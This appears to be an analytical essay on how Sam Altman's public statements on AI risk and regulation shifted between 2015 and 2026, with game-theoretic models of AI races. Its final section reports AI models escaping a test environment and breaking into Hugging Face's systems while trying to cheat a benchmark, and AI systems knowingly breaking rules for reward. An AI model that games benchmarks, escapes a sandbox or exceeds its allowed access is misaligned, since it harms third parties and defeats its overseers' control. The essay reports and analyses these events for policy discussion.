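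The risk of losing control of AI came up again in the summer. In a letter on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI down if it began advancing beyond human control. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, and he had discussed building such tools with the White House, according to Axios. In his long September post, he warned of both loss of human control and concentrated power.

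| Date | Danger he stressed | Remedy he offered |
|---|---|---|
| February and March 2015 | An indifferent system that nobody controls; also misuse | Regulation by a new agency |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction, with no cause given | None in the statement |
| 25 July 2024 | Authoritarian governments in the lead | A coalition led by the United States |
| 8 May 2025 | Authoritarian AI; unspecified "new risk areas" | American leadership and OpenAI's own testing |
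| 19 February 2026 | Control by one company or country; also pathogens | Wide access, resilience and a body like the IAEA |
| 14 September 2026 | Loss of human control; one person or company with too much power | A slower pace, federal safety rules and auditors |

### Did the danger move from the technology to its owner?

The table partly supports the claim that Altman stopped fearing the technology and started fearing whoever owns it. His emphasis clearly changed between 2023 and early 2026, but the claim oversimplifies the whole period.

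Altman worried from the start about who would control AI. In 2015 he expected the first serious dangers to involve people and machines working together, giving the example of someone using AI to wreck financial markets or air traffic control. In an early interview about OpenAI, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open?*, he feared a world with one AI far more powerful than anything else. He thought it would be equally bad if that system went "off the rails" or if "Dr. Evil" got hold of it. He proposed that many AIs, most of them controlled by good people, would keep the occasional bad actor in check. He made essentially the same argument in 2026 for spreading power widely.

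Altman's fear about who might own AI has changed less than the owner he has in mind, which was first a cartoon villain, then foreign governments, and then American rivals. In an interview quoted in The New World's *Rats in a sack*, he said some people in AI were effectively offering cures and cheap goods to people who would give up their autonomy "in the name of safety".

*Should AI be open?* also makes a good objection to worrying mainly about who owns AI. It criticizes people for discussing who will "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave. A dictator can misuse such a system only if he can control it. If nobody can, it makes little difference whether a dictatorship, a democracy or a company developed it. Altman's warnings about concentrated power therefore assume that engineers will solve the problem that in 2015 he thought most likely to kill everyone, at least well enough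 for someone to control the system.

The two fears can also lead to opposite policies. Someone who mainly fears loss of control may want only a few, closely watched developers, while someone who mainly fears concentrated power will want many. Altman chose the second policy in New Delhi, where he said that sharing control means accepting that "some things are going to go wrong" so that "one thing" does not go "mega-wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian rule. That trade-off is reasonable if the things that go wrong stay small, but much worse if they include an engineered pandemic, which he had mentioned a few minutes earlier, or the indifferent machine he warned about in 2015. His answer to the pathogen is resilience, but he didn't say how that would work against a machine nobody could control.

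### Why did his policy change?

None of this explains why Altman asked for licensing in 2023 and condemned prior approval two years later. People have offered at least four explanations, and the dates are stronger evidence against some than others.

Altman attributes his change of view to learning more about the world. He told Senator Brian Schatz in May 2025 that it had made him "more afraid" of policy going too far, with "really bad consequences", according to Lima-Strong's transcript. Part of this is plausible, because by then OpenAI had released several models stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. He had also watched California's legislature write a safety bill and seen OpenAI's new features arrive late in Europe. In New Delhi he said that releasing AI step by step had worked "surprisingly well so far".

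But Altman gave Schatz no example of a rule that had gone too far, and few rules for frontier models were in force to learn from. Governor Newsom had vetoed the California bill, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The uneventful releases are also weak evidence against licensing, because Altman had told senators in 2023 that it was meant for much more capable future models.

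Altman already distrusted regulators in 2015, when he wrote that technology was often over-regulated and that Washington had "broken all trust with the tech community". He still wanted rules as an exception, for cases where "the survival of humanity is in question". In 2025 he kept the general belief but did not mention the exception.

The idea that Altman learned from experience fits 2026 rather better. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. About two months later, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and Altman called for a slower pace. But the break-in cannot have started his return to supporting regulation, because he had called for safeguards in February and proposed his international forum on 1 July, ten days before it began.

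Another possibility is that Altman came to see staying ahead as a safety measure in itself. The best evidence is again his own words, because the closing lines of the op-ed make lower risk depend on democratic AI prevailing. His 2015 posts suggest how this might have happened. In them, he dismissed the worry about losing the lead because the lead was huge. In May 2025, four months after DeepSeek published R1, he told Cruz that American models were the best in the world but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Someone who accepted regulation because his side was far ahead could become more wary of it as the gap closed without contradicting himself.

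DeepSeek's breakthrough may well have hardened Altman's position, but it came six months after the op-ed and five months after OpenAI opposed the California bill. The explanation also fits poorly with what he told a Senate committee that was deciding how to keep the American lead in AI. If he thought that lead would help prevent a catastrophe, he had good reason to describe the catastrophe to the committee, but he talked about iPhones, data centres and the EU instead.

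Critics usually attribute the change to money. The Center for AI Policy had said the same of the op-ed, and in October 2024 it accused OpenAI of rushing out its o1 model before outside evaluators had enough time to finish their tests. The dates fit this explanation fairly well, because OpenAI's need for chips, electricity and foreign customers grew greatly between the two Senate hearings. Altman wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" in both the op-ed and the 2025 testimony.

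OpenAI's commercial interests were not new, though. The company was lobbying Brussels eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing. Mother Jones (2026), whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, cites a New Yorker investigation that found he had publicly welcomed regulation while quietly lobbying against it. If that is right, the main change by 2025 was in what he was willing to say in public.

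Platformer gives a later example of the company's lobbying. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected it from liability if someone used its models to cause serious harm, as long as it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. (Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

The warning about concentrated power has also been commercially useful to OpenAI. In April 2026 its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story relied on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that the company's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic. Altman had made the broader point in New Delhi two months before the memo, so it did not originate with the sales team.

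Commercial interest less easily explains why OpenAI asked for binding rules in 2026, when it needed more money than ever. It could still be the reason, since rules might win back public trust or slow down rivals. But if commercial interest can explain both opposing regulation and asking for it, it doesn't predict very much.

The remaining explanation is politics. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described the May hearing as an early sign of how companies were "shifting their postures" in response to the new Congress. Fortune (2025) pointed out that lawmakers themselves had focused mainly on safety and regulation in 2023. Mowshowitz's post includes the guess that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes".

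Trump's return cannot have started the change, because the op-ed appeared more than three months before the election and OpenAI opposed the California bill in August 2024, while Biden was president. His return could explain why Altman went further afterwards. Altman had asked for international safety norms in the op-ed, but he asked the Senate for nothing similar in 2025. Trump's return does not explain why OpenAI called for mandatory rules in September 2026, when Trump still opposed strict regulation.

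A broader explanation, that Altman adapts to whoever is listening, is still plausible. By April 2026 his audience included a worried public. Platformer cites a survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly. The best evidence for this explanation comes from 2025, when he said almost nothing about catastrophe to senators and then talked about the Manhattan Project on a podcast. Witnesses mostly answer the questions they get, and these senators asked about China, chips and electricity, but Altman could have said more about catastrophe in his written testimony.

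### What the evidence can show about motive

The dates rule out any account in which one event changed Altman's mind. His public position had moved by July 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough and Trump's victory, and it had begun to move back before the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI's growing needs and a real belief in American leadership could both have influenced him from the beginning. His public statements don't make it possible to tell these motives apart, because until 2026 both were mostly reasons to support the same policies.

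His early warnings are easier to judge because he published the 2015 posts months before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI model to sell or AI regulator to please. They are good evidence that he was afraid. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence*, a commentary on OpenAI's May 2023 post, concluded that he was sincere and had been consistent since 2015. That judgment came before the op-ed, and his sincerity in 2015 doesn't prove that he was still sincere in 2025.

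People who worked with Altman disagree about how far to trust what he says. According to Mother Jones, an unnamed OpenAI board member told the New Yorker that he had a strong desire to please people in any given interaction and little concern for the consequences of deceiving them. Sue Yoon, a former board member, was less harsh, saying he was no "Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself of the changing stories in his sales pitches. If Yoon is right, it may be a mistake to ask whether he changed his policy out of conviction or self-interest, since he would have come to believe whatever OpenAI needed him to say. Internal messages from the two years between the hearings might show when he gave up on licensing and what he told colleagues about it. Without them, decisions that cost OpenAI money or slowed it down are better evidence than his speeches.

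## Would winning the race make catastrophe less likely?

Altman's race argument could be right whatever his reasons for making it. Its strongest form is roughly as follows. Somebody will build AI powerful enough to threaten everyone, and the democratic side would take more care over it than its rivals would. If that side is well ahead when AI becomes that dangerous, it can slow down, work on safety and still finish first, so it should build up a lead while it can.

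The argument depends on four assumptions. The leader has to be more careful than its rival. It eventually has to use its lead for safety work, rather than to get further ahead or sell more products. It has to protect the technology from theft, because a rival that stole the model weights would catch up. And the rival has to be close enough to overtake the leader if it doesn't hurry.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but first set out the case for it. They define a country as racing when the goal of reaching AGI first drives most of what it does about AI development, so a country can lead without racing. The case for racing, as they present it, depends on a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate the whole world. If AGI gives that advantage to whoever controls it first, no country can risk coming second.

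They also report the argument that slowing AI development would slow safety research. Alignment researchers may need more capable models, both because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones and because strong models could do some of the research. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that extra time automatically makes AI safer. But it only supports having an advanced model to study, and a leader could study one for a year before building the next.

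A democratic victory in the AI race could prevent two harms. The first is humans losing control of an AI system. This would hurt everyone, whoever built the system, so a democratic victory helps only to the extent that democratic developers are more careful. The second is a government using AI it controls to make authoritarian rule permanent. A democratic victory helps prevent this more directly, provided the winner stays democratic.

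### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the argument works. Suppose that at a careful pace the democratic side has a 60% chance of leading, and that the chance of losing control of AI is 10% if it leads and 20% if its rival does. The total risk of losing control is then 60% of 10% plus 40% of 20%, which is 14%.

Suppose racing raises the democratic side's chance of leading to 80%, but the hurry adds d percentage points to the risk whoever leads. The total risk is then (80% × 10%) + (20% × 20%) + d, or 12% + d. Racing therefore lowers the risk only if d is below 2 points.

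The 2 points come from multiplying the improved chance of leading (20 points) by the difference in risk between the two sides (10 points). People who find the race argument obvious may have a much larger difference in mind. Racing would be worthwhile as long as d stayed below 8 points if the rival's risk were 50%, but it would never be worthwhile if the two sides were equally careful.

The example also assumes that the rival doesn't respond. If the rival speeds up too and the democratic side's chance of leading falls back to 60%, the total is 14% + d, which is worse than the total at a careful pace for any d above zero.

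Including authoritarian rule changes the answer a good deal. Suppose that when the rival leads and keeps control of its AI, lasting authoritarian rule follows half the time, and that this is as bad as losing control. Authoritarian rule then adds 16 points to the total at a careful pace, but only about 8 with racing, because the rival leads less often. Under these assumptions, racing helps as long as d is below about 11 points. For someone who considers authoritarian rule half as bad as loss of control, the limit is about 6 points.

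Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race could also end democracy in the country that wins it. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A race would add to the danger because the winner would have to work quickly and in secret, with little public oversight. If the AI stayed under control, but the chance of democracy ending were 10% after a careful victory and 20% after a hurried one, the case for racing would almost disappear.

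| Harms counted | Total at a careful pace | Total when racing | Racing helps if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 14% | 12% + d | 2 points |
| The above, and authoritarian rule by the rival | 30% | 20% + 0.9d | About 11 points |
| All of the above, and authoritarian rule by the democratic side's own leaders | 35.4% | 34.4% + 0.74d | About 1.4 points |

Nobody has measured d or any of the other numbers, so reasonable people could fill in the table differently and disagree about racing. The last row matters especially for Altman because he warned repeatedly in 2026 about power concentrated in one company or country. His 2024 argument becomes weaker the more seriously he takes that danger at home.

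### Racing to the precipice

The example assumes that racing adds risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show where that extra risk comes from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a number μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

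Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by s × e. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by that tiny amount divided by n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every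 team takes full precautions.

The table below applies the model's formulas to a case in which μ is 1, so that capability and safety have equal weight.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

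Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in most situations so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know least. If every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. AI developers publish their test scores, so the real race is probably closer to the last column than to the first.

Part of the model supports Altman. When everyone's capability is known, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead therefore makes the winner more careful. But the model assigns leads by luck, so it can't show whether it is worth taking risks to build one. Nor can it be used to test the assumption that democracies would be more careful, because all the teams have the same values.

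The results on enmity are less helpful to him. Saying that there is no third option besides democratic and authoritarian AI implies to both sides that the other's success would be intolerable, which pushes enmity towards 1. The model also favours mergers between teams, like the one OpenAI suggested in May 2023, over several competing efforts, which Altman has praised since.

### Would both sides rather stop?

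Katzke and Futerman argue against racing while accepting the race argument's premises that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A government that expected to lose the race would have good reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. If it thought it could still win, it might hold back, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

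The case for winning the race relies on a lead long enough to leave time for safety work, but a lead that long may also provoke a war. A lead large enough to overwhelm every other military before rivals could respond would also make loss of control more likely, because AI would have to improve extremely fast and methods for controlling it might not keep up.

Whether countries can avoid the race depends on what each most wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that supporters of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country most wants to race alone and will race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country most wants neither to race and races only because it fears the other will.

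Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a table of payoffs. Read to fit their text, the table gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Even an imperfect inspection system could provide that much confidence.

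They also describe a case in which racing makes sense. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A government that puts national survival first would continue. But the 20% is an estimate of what China will do, and a treaty that brought that chance below 10% would reverse the decision.

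Some people who support a lead over China can accept this argument. Katzke and Futerman say that keeping a general technological advantage over China need not involve a race to superintelligence. They overstate Altman's 2024 op-ed when they cite it as an argument for a new Manhattan Project, since he asked for security, infrastructure, trade rules and global norms. Their criticism applies fully only to people who expect superintelligence to bring military dominance.

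The danger of war is also uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count being overtaken, war and loss of control as the three main dangers of a race. But they doubt that either superpower would attack a nuclear-armed rival over data centres, at least while politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a country has less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to race or to start a war if it falls behind.

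Verification may be the weakest part of the case for mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to spot because it would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. That seemed more plausible in 2024. OpenAI now expects superintelligence to come from the work that produces ChatGPT, so an inspector might struggle to tell the next commercial product from a forbidden project. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

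*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, extends the 2013 model. Each of two countries either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses and takes full precautions. The model also allows the harm from a catastrophe to be greater than the benefit of winning safely. If both countries fear catastrophe enough, both pause even without an agreement. If neither fears it enough, both race, and this is most likely when they are almost level. Between these two cases, under some conditions, both would pause if they trusted each other.

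In Roussel and colleagues' fourth case, the leader pauses and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Altman and others worry about this when they oppose slowing down alone. In the model, a catastrophe harms both countries equally, but the harm has to be greater for the country behind to prefer a pause than for the leader to. Making China take the danger more seriously might therefore do as much good as staying ahead of China. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. They think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that it will grow as more people recognize the risk.

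### Is China racing, and does saying so matter?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the fourth assumption is weaker than Altman suggests. There is some evidence against them. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But one company's plan doesn't show that China has a national programme, and American companies often announce similar plans. A country only months behind could also take the lead without deciding to race for it.

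Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of a real race from those of talking about one, and warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. At the time, the talk came partly from China's own announcements about global leadership. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later research that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how American technology companies have since promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

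A country that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too, so a false claim that a rival is racing can become true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this a central objection to racing. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but deny that China is certain to, and point out that American behaviour affects what China does. Keeping quiet about a real competitor would be foolish, but a government can protect model weights and build power stations without announcing that everything depends on winning.

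### Spreading AI or withholding chips

Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agree that authoritarian governments must not lead in AI, but Altman wants to prevent this by getting more countries to use American technology, while Amodei wants to keep advanced chips away from China. According to The Next Web, Amodei says strict chip controls would determine whether the world has one AI superpower or two.

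In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave a safety reason for this policy, arguing that if democracies delayed their rivals by a few years, they could use some of that time to build powerful AI more carefully. This plan would put the race argument's second assumption into practice. It also has an advantage over hurrying, because it lengthens the lead by slowing the other side. In the example with invented numbers, controls that raised the democratic side's chance of leading to 80% without making it hurry would cut the risk of losing control from 14% to 12%.

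But a country that can't get chips may take more risks with the ones it has. In the same example, the benefit disappears if the controls raise the rival's own risk from 20% to 30%. The policy can also increase enmity. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who took that call seriously would probably conclude that China needed its own advanced AI as soon as possible.

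Altman's plan would help mainly against authoritarian rule, and how much it helps depends partly on which governments buy the AI. It has less to do with loss of control. Selling AI to friendly countries brings in money for research and may keep some governments from depending on China, but it does not make the most advanced models safer. It also requires advanced chips in more places, each of which needs protection from thieves.

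Amodei also supports regulating AI in the United States, which some people in Washington think would help China. David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI adviser, said in August 2026 that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. He adds that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material quite strictly. The comparison is imperfect because the government ran the nuclear weapons programme itself, but it shows that a country can regulate a dangerous technology and still stay ahead.

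### The open-weight letter

The two plans came into conflict in July 2026, when the Trump administration was deciding how to respond to Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. On 24 July dozens of companies signed a letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

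The signatories say that American leadership depends less on any single frontier model than on getting AI into factories, hospitals and small businesses. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They also ask policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with the theft of closed models' capabilities.

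Companies on every side have commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a chipmaker like Nvidia profits from every additional model that needs its hardware, while free models could lower the prices OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. By that reasoning, OpenAI had a financial motive not to sign, so its signature is some evidence of its views, though it didn't commit the company to anything.

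Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, which he considers a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He most feared an authoritarian government having more powerful AI than the United States. He said a ban would not address this, because the most dangerous model might be one a developer trained in secret for the Chinese military. He wanted to stop chip sales and smuggling, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

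He also disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years. This is a strong reply to the letter, whose security argument is mainly about cyberattacks. Amodei added that such tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to them because it has as much to fear from biological weapons as anyone.

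The statement does not mention using a lead to build AI more carefully. Amodei says in it that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, which would leave little time to do so. Openly releasing a frontier model would leave no time, because it would give every rival the weights that Altman's first demand in 2024 was meant to protect from theft. OpenAI can support both open weights and a protected lead only if it keeps the weights of its best models private, as it has so far.

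### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI once responded very differently to the danger of a race. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be that project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

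In the 2013 model, such a promise would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. The promise applied wherever the other project was based, so in principle it could have covered a Chinese one. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and left the details to later agreements. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, so it always planned to compete.

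Altman's April 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside for another project (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI said the same year that its original charter still governs it, so its promise to do so may formally stand. If so, the obvious project to step aside for is Anthropic's, since Anthropic is at least close to OpenAI in capability and says it puts safety first. Altman has instead told his staff that OpenAI must not fall behind.

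### What happened when control failed

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that the models were trying to cheat on a benchmark. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations that followed as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward.

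These incidents were far from a catastrophe, and they happened while the companies were deliberately testing the models' hacking skills, but they show that control can fail inside a leading American laboratory. They are not evidence that American developers are less careful than Chinese ones, because a laboratory in second place may not have reached the same dangers yet. The leader has to handle each new capability before anyone has experience with it, a disadvantage that the race argument usually leaves out.

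The break-in doesn't settle the argument about open weights either. OpenAI's models were closed, but that did not prevent the break-in. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself.

OpenAI's response is some of the best evidence on whether a leader will use its lead to improve safety. The company paused parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn reported on 18 August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it improved its monitoring of the models' reasoning and made its test environments harder to escape. OpenAI said it acted partly because Astra, an unreleased model, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety rules. Astra was not involved in the attack, so that part of the decision was a precaution.

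Still, the two-week delay was short, about a fifteenth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average. OpenAI also acted only after its models had attacked another company. If researchers found a serious problem with a model close to superintelligence, a much longer delay might be necessary, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would accept one.

Pausing would also be a harder decision because OpenAI's closest competitor is American. A company that stops for six months might lose its place to Anthropic or Google long before China caught up. The United States can use its lead to work on safety only if the leading companies slow down together, and no single company can arrange that. Altman seems to accept this. According to Axios, he wants the government, rather than any one company, to control the tools for slowing AI development.
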